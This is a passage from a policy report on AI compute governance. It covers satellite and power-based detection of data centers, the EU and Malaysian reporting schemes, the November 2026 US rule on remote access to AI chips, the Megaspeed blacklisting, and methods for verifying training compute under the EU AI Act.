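Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a test of a data center classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish an exact size limit for detection, but there is reason to expect one because small clusters can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

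| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Packaged air conditioning | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s is small by current standards, but at 40 percent of its peak speed it could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about five months. A cluster that size could plausibly be hidden in an ordinary warehouse. It might be even easier to hide in an existing data center, which already has generators, cooling and a substation, so the owner might be able to replace some ordinary servers with AI chips without changing anything visible from above.

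Electricity records can help identify AI data centers because AI chips draw power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and some US crypto mines draw as much as 500 megawatts. Investigators need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and an owner can avoid the grid by generating power on site.

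Cameras can't detect underground sites, but sensors may pick up the vibration of their fans and compressors. The sensors have to be close by, so they can confirm a suspected site but are of little use for searching a country. An owner can also dampen the vibration.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. By their rough count, a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner, which sets an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

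### Making operators report

Governments can also require operators to declare their sites. The EU does this to monitor energy use, under a regulation the European Commission adopted in March 2024. In November 2026, Malaysia announced a plan to keep restricted chips from leaving the country. As of 1 December, the plan was not law. The government expected to put a bill before Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

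| | EU rules as adopted in 2024 | Malaysian plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, except those used only for defense or civil protection | Data center operators |
| What | Location, floor area, installed power, energy and water use, waste heat, server capacity and data traffic | Location, power use, imports of GPUs under US export controls, operators and hyperscale customers |
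| To whom | A European database, directly or through a national authority | The Malaysian government |
| What is published | Totals for each country and the EU; figures for individual sites in the database are confidential | Not settled |

The EU's reporting threshold is a twentieth of the size at which the satellite classifier worked reliably, so reporting can reveal sites too small to identify from images, if their owners comply. But the EU does not ask how many AI chips a site has, and outsiders cannot use the published totals to check a particular building.

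Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that Malaysian officials could look for missing GPUs by comparing declared imports with electricity use, but warns that power alone cannot give a reliable count. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, so with Epoch AI's allowances for servers, networks and cooling, a site drawing 100 megawatts could be running about 59,000 H100s or 41,000 B200s at full power. Chips also often run below their rated power, and some wait months for installation.

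Another reason low consumption is weak evidence of smuggling is that operators may overstate their expected demand. In June 2025, Malaysian data centers used only 603 megawatts, or 47 percent of the maximum demand they had declared, according to W.Media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025). The country's Energy Commission suspected that some companies had applied for electricity speculatively. Malaysia now plans to charge operators for capacity they reserve but do not use, which should make their declarations more realistic. A reliable check would still require counting the chips on site, and the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has not said whether inspectors would do so.

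Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of buyers. His ministry also had no details of the data centers' customers in China. Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in the article, said operators had never had to disclose such information and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them.

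Some data center operators may not know who is using the chips in their buildings. A colocation company, for example, provides the building, power and cooling and can report how much electricity a tenant uses, but its tenants install their own machines and may rent them out to others. Satellite surveys can also fail to identify the user, even at well-known sites. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha data center but marks the entry as speculative.

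## Identifying who rents the computing power

The US wrote its export controls on AI chips to restrict sales, and for years they seemed not to cover rentals. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could pay a data center in Malaysia to use one over the internet. For training a model, a long rental can be about as good as a purchase. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the US think tank CSIS, cites an early example from the Financial Times, in which the Chinese AI company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips after the controls of October 2022 but could still rent access to them through third parties.

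Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but the article points out that smuggling was hardly necessary when renting the chips in these neighboring countries appeared to be legal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

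### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a company to establish who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before serving it. Banks have long worked under such rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending them to companies that rent out computing power. The scheme would work roughly like this:

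1. The government and the industry agree on a threshold of computing power, high enough to spare ordinary customers, and revise it as technology changes.
2. When a customer wants more than that, the provider verifies its identity and finds out who owns it.
3. The provider keeps records of the customer and of the computing power it uses.
4. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government.
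5. If the risk is too great, the provider refuses or suspends the service.

Egan and Heim argue that checking who rents computing power gives a government finer control than a ban on chip sales. A seller cannot take back a chip, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time. They also want other countries to adopt similar rules, since a customer that fails the checks in one country could otherwise rent in another.

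In January 2024, BIS proposed a broader scheme in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including the real owners of corporate customers, and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report transactions that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The Commerce Department would have been able to ban or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or countries.

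BIS had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed at the end of his first term, while the AI reports were based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a narrower KYC requirement. It made customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access a condition of licenses to sell H200-class chips to China.

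### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had also tried to control where AI chips went. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers and required export licenses worldwide, and it created an export-control category for the weights of certain AI models. US law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the industry and US allies protested, and that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For the next year and a half, it was unclear which parts still applied.

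BIS settled this with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule abolishes the tiers, the category for model weights and several license exceptions, but keeps the provision that extends US controls to certain chips made abroad with US technology. It also adds a section, 15 CFR 744.24, to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rulebook for US exports. The section deals with remote access to chips in foreign data centers.

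BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), BIS did not consult the public before issuing the rule. However, it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the text.

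BIS now uses "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", so "SI semiconductors" are AI chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule leaves the technical definitions of the controlled chips unchanged.

### One sale under the new rule

Suppose a server maker wants to ship 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data center in Germany. The operator plans to rent all 800 chips to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company. Whether the server maker needs a license depends on five questions:

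1. Are the goods covered? The rule applies to advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, so these servers count.
2. Where is the data center? It can be in any country except the United States.
3. Who will use the chips? The rule concerns companies with headquarters in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places under US arms embargoes, and companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there (below, "restricted companies"). The German subsidiary is one because of its Chinese parent.
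4. How much computing power will they get? The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's power, and 800 H100s add up to about 12.7 million.
5. Does the server maker know all this?

If the answer to the last question is yes, it needs a license. The usual license exceptions do not apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness that one is highly probable. BIS expects the server maker to obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks, including whether any of the data center's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by someone in a restricted country. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping.

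The limit applies to the access the data center gives restricted companies, whatever the size of the order. If the German site already rents more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, a server maker that knows this would seem to need a license to send the site even one more server.

The rule also covers indirect access, such as when the operator rents the chips to an independent German AI company that trains a model for a Chinese client. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule as covering customers that train models for a restricted company, take part in such training or provide models to one. Read literally, "provide models" could include a European developer that sells a Chinese client access to its chatbot. BIS may need to clarify how far the rule extends.

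The operator's duties continue after delivery. If it first rents the chips to a German carmaker and switches to a Chinese company two years later, BIS treats the switch as an "in-country transfer" that needs a license, even though the chips stay in the same rack. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Sellers that ship without a license must now tell the recipient that such a change needs permission. According to a separate article in The National Law Review (2026), chips already installed abroad can also become subject to the rule if their use changes.

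### Existing services, recommendation systems and five more countries

A data center that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies before 19 November must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS appears to mean the limit of 12 million TPP.

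The rule exempts chips that only run a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks, filters or suggests products or content. An online shop or a social media company could therefore rent a large cluster to choose what its users see next. The supplier must report details of the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, video or software do not qualify. Katten warns that the exemption contradicts the rule's preamble, which says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a license. A company should have BIS confirm the exemption before relying on it.

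A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Sending advanced AI chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, now requires a license whatever the chips are for. BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with US enforcement, and it can add more countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that if a country tolerates evasion, Commerce may also impose import restrictions or blacklist companies.

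US-based recipients and their subsidiaries do not need this license. Instead, the exporter must send BIS a monthly report on the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. A US cloud company with a data center in Malaysia can therefore bring in chips more easily than a local competitor. But section 744.24 has no such exemption, so the US company still needs permission to rent chips totaling more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

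### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

BIS calculates TPP from the manufacturer's figures for a chip's peak speed:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula has a factor of two because this counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. Dividing the limit by the exact figure gives

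12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center therefore exceeds the limit with 758 H100s. The table uses The National Law Review's approximate TPP figures for other products.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
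| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit, equivalent to about 758 H100s, is low by the standards of frontier AI. The Abilene campus has more than 1,300 times as much computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies send a customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the limit. BIS's guidance of May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, and 758 H100s need less than one megawatt. However, that many H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over six months.

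A cluster that small is very hard to recognize in satellite images, so BIS has to rely mainly on what sellers and operators learn about their customers.

### Splitting an order to stay below the limit

A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. It would then have 3,500 chips with about 55 million TPP, more than four times the limit, but no single provider would supply more than 12 million. The separate clusters would be a poor substitute for one large cluster when training a single big model, but adequate for training five smaller models or running finished ones.

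The rule deals with part of this problem by adding up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", including over digital links. This stops a provider from avoiding the limit by spreading one customer's chips over several of its connected sites. If a customer connected clusters from five providers, BIS could perhaps argue that they had become linked, but none of the providers would necessarily know about the other four. Only the customer would know the total, but the license requirement applies to those who sell or hold the hardware.

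BIS can tell individual companies by letter that specified exports need a license. That would help if it learned of such an arrangement from an informant or an intelligence agency. Egan and Heim's scheme has the same weakness, because a customer that stays below the threshold with every provider never appears in a report. To detect such customers, a government would need to collect reports of much smaller rentals and compare them across providers, which would reduce the privacy of more customers.

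The customer could also split the order among five shell companies at one data center. If each rented 200 H100s, together they would have 15.8 million TPP. The ownership checks are meant to expose this, and BIS writes in its preamble that they should prevent evasion "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a shell company refuses to name its owners, that is a red flag the seller has to resolve, but one that names a false owner and provides convincing documents might pass, unless the provider or the seller had other reasons for suspicion.

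It is less clear whether unrelated restricted companies count toward the same total. WilmerHale describes the limit as applying to the access restricted companies receive at a data center, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. A data center with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, would exceed the limit if their rentals are combined, but not if each customer is counted separately.

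### Megaspeed

The case of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to identify who rents computing power. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that US authorities began investigating the company in 2024 over concerns that it was helping Chinese buyers obtain restricted technology. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list.

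Commerce took another 17 months to act, adding Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Companies on this blacklist need a license to receive US goods, software or technology, and BIS usually refuses it. Commerce also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all with some link to Megaspeed, according to an official quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026).

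The official filing, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), bases the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. The listing does not establish that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged the company, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. US officials also suspect its founder, Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. No court has found this, and China calls the accusation groundless.

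The rentals are separate from the alleged diversion. Bloomberg estimated from trade records that Megaspeed bought $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment. NextShark, citing The Next Web, reports that Megaspeed rented much of it to Alibaba, the Chinese internet group. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, they could have passed every location check, including one by Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, while Alibaba used them despite not being allowed to buy them. Another blacklisted company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba unit, according to Bloomberg. Alibaba calls Apex's blacklisting "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

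Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties* calls Alice Huang the controlling shareholder, while Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Both could be true, because an executive can give up her job and keep her shares. A know-your-customer (KYC) check of only the company's current managers would miss a former executive who still held a controlling stake.

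Section 744.24 also doesn't clearly cover a company whose controlling shareholder is an individual. The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, and Megaspeed is headquartered in Singapore. If it has no Chinese parent company, Megaspeed may not count as a restricted company, even if its main owner lives in China. The KYC checks should still reveal such an owner, because they cover control by any person in a restricted country, but the rule seems to leave open what the seller should then do. That gap would matter less for a company like Megaspeed if it rented mainly to Alibaba, which is a restricted company under any reading of the rule.

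Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent partly blamed Nvidia, asking on CNBC whether it had known its client and made a robust effort to avoid selling to "pass-through shell companies". Under the new rule, a seller in Nvidia's position would have to ask for the results of Megaspeed's own customer checks before shipping. NextShark, citing The Star, reports that Malaysia plans to tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies. That would cut the companies off from machines already in Malaysia, which the Entity List does not directly do.

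### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS long held that renting out computing power was not an export, a position that Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* traces back nearly 20 years. It advised companies that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. It now relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but WilmerHale considers it unclear whether that law authorizes every part of the rule.

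In a passage of the rule quoted by TechCrunch, BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls". That description is reasonable for new sales, because shipping a server to Germany is an export and BIS has long attached conditions to what buyers do with controlled goods. It is harder to justify calling a change of customers a "transfer" when the chips stay where they are and the same company still owns them.

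The 90-day requirement has the weakest basis, because an existing service can continue without any shipment or change of use. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would exempt a data center from. Operators may comply anyway, because many will want the next generation of chips, which BIS could deny them.

BIS also claims that some rentals have needed a license since 2023. In October of that year, it restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. BIS now says that this includes chips in a data center where a restricted company is the purchaser or remotely uses more than half of the total computing power. This older control, in section 744.23, has no minimum of 12 million TPP, so a rental may need a license under one control but not the other. The table shows how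 BIS's reading of both sections applies to data centers that contain only H100s and rent some of them to one Chinese company.

| Chips in the data center | Chips rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Over half (older control) | Over 12 million TPP (new control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes |
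| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | No | Yes |

The National Law Review remarks, with some sarcasm, that many companies in China and Southeast Asia will be surprised to learn that they may have been breaking the law for three years. The 2023 text did not explicitly mention renting, and BIS's published advice suggested that the rules did not cover it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". A company accused of an old violation could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning.

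BIS nevertheless says that companies in violation should report themselves. Voluntary disclosure often earns leniency, but here a company would have to concede an interpretation that a court might reject. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before disclosing. If BIS's interpretation is correct, it would probably affect the rentals that Alibaba is said to have made from Megaspeed, depending on how much of the capacity Alibaba used.

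### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this dispute. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would allow BIS to regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. Senators David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons back the Senate version, but the bill had not become law by 18 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

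The act could also close a gap in the new rule. Section 744.24 applies only to foreign data centers, because chips installed in the United States have never been exported. The rule would not stop a Chinese company from moving its work from Malaysia to Texas and renting as many chips as it liked. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill covers remote access to computing power in the United States and expects it to require KYC-style checks. The main earlier attempt to make US operators identify their foreign customers was the unfinished 2024 proposal.

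The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. Representative Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, and his committee approved it a month later. The bill addresses sales, and by itself would do little about rentals. A Chinese company that lost access to H200s because Congress blocked their export would have even more reason to rent chips abroad.

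### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Katten advises operators to comply by screening customers and their real owners, obtaining statements about how customers will use the chips, and adding up each customer group's total processing performance (TPP) across linked sites. Contracts should prohibit resale to restricted companies and give the operator the right to audit, suspend or terminate the service. Banks that lend to data centers should run similar checks. Hyperscalers already have compliance departments, but a neocloud with a few thousand chips may have to build one, which could push smaller firms to sell only to customers they know.

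The privacy problem comes partly from the wording of the KYC provision. A license is necessary only above 12 million TPP, but the seller is expected to find out whether "any data center customers" have owners in a restricted country. Read literally, this includes a customer renting a single chip. The data center also has to give the seller information about its customers, even though the seller may supply competitors or rent out chips itself. An operator that has promised its customers confidentiality might have to choose between breaking a contract and losing its supply of chips. A trusted auditor could ease the conflict by checking the customer list and giving the seller only the result, if BIS accepted that as sufficient.

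*AI Export Controls*, by the US think tank American Action Forum, warns that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably limit AI innovation in the United States as well as hinder its adversaries. US companies would lose revenue if foreign customers went elsewhere. Section 744.24 applies worldwide, so a restricted customer could not avoid it by switching to a non-US cloud company that used Nvidia's or AMD's advanced chips. The customer would have to find a data center with other hardware, such as Huawei's. The rule therefore gives Chinese developers another reason to use Chinese chips, and foreign data centers with many Chinese clients a reason to buy them.

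How many will switch depends on how good those chips are and how many Huawei can deliver. Nobody can yet measure the rule's effect, because in early December 2026 it is only weeks old. The license decisions due by mid-February should give a first indication, since they will show whether BIS lets existing Chinese customers stay or forces them to look for another supplier.

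## Measuring what the chips are used for

A provider can know who its customer is without knowing whether the customer is training a model or how large that model is. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, which equals the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reach. The European Commission (2025) uses this formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

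Suppose a customer rents 760 H100s, just over the US limit of 12 million TPP. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the job reaches 40 percent of the peak, the cluster performs

760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

In 90 days, the cluster would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It would need about 385 days to reach 10²⁵, the threshold in the AI Act, or just over six months with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the length of the numbers, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* follows the same convention.

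The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the model itself. For many large language models, the total is roughly

6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The developer can use either formula, but a compute provider normally has figures only for the first. A regulator that obtained both results could compare them, and ask questions if a supposedly small model had used far more chip time than its size explains.

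### What developers must report in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the abilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk". The developer, which the Act calls the model's "provider", must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties do not fall on the company that rents out the chips.

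The developer has to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer gives the number to two significant figures and explains its method. It can also argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size.

The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The total also depends on what the developer includes:

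| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the model, including simulated attacks |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights become part of the new one | Training a "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate |
| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |

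The most significant exclusion is parent models, because a small model can inherit much of a larger model's ability while its own compute total stays low. Calculations that developers repeat to save memory are also excluded. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body, leaves these out too because they do not make the model more capable.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models must also document their computing power and energy use, although many open-source models are exempt. Under the *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice, they give this information to the authorities only when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, asks for it.

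The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says it will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

The weakness is that developers supply the numbers themselves. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

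### What billing records can show

A provider's bills list the number and type of chips and the hours of use, which cover three of the four quantities in the formula. They don't include the fourth, the share of peak speed that the chips reached. The 760 H100s in the example would be billed as about 1.64 million chip-hours over 90 days. Setting the share to 100 percent gives an upper limit of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations with 16-bit numbers, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ with 8-bit numbers.

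Billing records are therefore more useful for ruling customers out than for identifying large training runs. A customer that has used fewer than about 1.4 million H100-hours cannot have reached 10²⁵ operations on them, even at the peak 8-bit speed. At 40 percent of the peak 16-bit speed, reaching that threshold takes about 7 million H100-hours. A customer whose usage falls between those figures might have passed the threshold, depending on how it used the chips.

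Egan and Heim, who proposed know-your-customer checks for compute providers, suggest that providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours. According to Ansari, a warning would follow when the total reached set fractions of the legal threshold, without anyone looking at the customer's code or data. But the total would include work the EU doesn't count, such as testing, and work that isn't training. It would also leave out hours on chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

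### Telling training from inference

A provider can narrow down the total by looking at how the chips behave. None of the signals in the table requires access to the customer's code.

| Signal | Typical of training | Typical of public inference |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between chips | Heavy across the whole cluster, because the chips keep exchanging results | Mostly within small groups of chips that run one copy of the model |
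| Traffic with the internet | Little after the training data has arrived | Constant requests and answers |
| Power | High and fairly steady for long periods | Rises and falls with demand |
| Length of job | Days to months, with a clear end | Open-ended |

Ansari cites classifiers that used data on power, network traffic, memory and processor activity to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Researchers trained the classifiers on records from a computing center at MIT, where presumably no users were trying to disguise their work. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against users who do, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

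A classifier that is 95 percent accurate would produce many false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs and that it mislabels 5 percent of each kind of job. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so only about one in six alarms would be correct.

Power consumption is weaker evidence on its own. Climate simulations and financial models can also keep a large cluster busy for a long time, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would be mistaken for AI training. A developer could run pointless calculations to make a cluster's power use look steady, or send dummy traffic over the internet.

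Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is hard to classify work from such outside measurements when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. They suggest instead limiting what the chips can do. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but a very slow link to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups in training a large model.

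A group of chips has to send far more data in ordinary training than in inference. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that each chip in a large inference cluster produces 2,000 tokens per second. At about 17 bits per token, a group of 128 chips would send out 4.4 megabits per second. In ordinary training, the group would have to exchange a correction for every parameter with other groups at every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16-bit corrections, one step would take about four days over the same link. A group could avoid this exchange by training alone, but 128 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

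Inspectors could enforce such a limit without seeing any code, but they would need physical access to the cables. The limit would also become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

### Training that looks like inference

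Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training from serving customers. The model attempts many tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. While the model generates its attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers.

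In an example from the Commission's rule on private training data, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten, and has to count the operations used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. If the samples are of equal length, generation would account for 77 percent of the operations. If the developer trained on all 100 samples, that share would fall to 25 percent. The rule is about synthetic data, but the same logic would seem to cover answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

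A classifier that used only data from the chips could mistake most of this work for inference. Internet traffic might help, since the answers don't go to outside users. But a company whose own researchers use a model heavily would also have busy chips and little outside traffic. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need some access to the developer's records to find out whether the answers later changed the model's weights.

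### Accounting for every chip-hour

The stronger proposals start from a complete account of a data center's work. The operator declares what every chip did, and inspectors check the declarations. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It succeeds if the time left unexplained is too short for a forbidden training run:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − verified chip-hours

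This test is demanding for the largest sites. Over 90 days, a campus like Abilene has about 2.2 billion H100-equivalent hours available. The 7 million hours needed to reach 10²⁵ operations are 0.3 percent of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7 percent of the chips' time. Ordinary breakdowns and idle periods could easily exceed the remaining 0.3 percent. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations would make the task easier by widening the margin to about 3 percent.

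In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish two tasks for such an inspection: establishing that the declared work happened as described, and establishing that the data center did nothing else. Re-running parts of a training run mainly addresses the first, while fingerprinting a cluster's traffic is intended to expose undeclared work.

### Re-running part of a training run

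Ansari describes proposals by Jia and colleagues and by Shavit to use checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, as evidence. The developer would keep the saved weights and a record of which data the model was trained on, and in what order. It would also promptly give the inspector a hash of each checkpoint, so that the developer could not falsify the training history later.

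The inspector then picks some segments of the run at random. For each one, a trusted computer loads the weights from the start of the segment, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the resulting weights with the next saved copy. Small deviations are normal because chips can round the same calculation differently. A large deviation suggests that the developer used different data or code, or did not do the declared work.

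The chance of catching a false record depends on the number of checks. Cankaya and colleagues give the formula for random samples:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the share of false records and k the number of checks. If 5 percent of the segments are false, 60 checks will find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If only one segment in a thousand is false, the same 60 checks will find it about 6 percent of the time. The checks are also expensive. For a run of 10²⁵ operations divided into 1,000 equal segments, re-running 60 would keep 760 H100s busy for 23 days.

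The inspector doesn't need to see the weights or the data if the repeat happens in a data center both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the things somebody still has to build. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need for a shared facility, but Shavit found them too inefficient at this scale.

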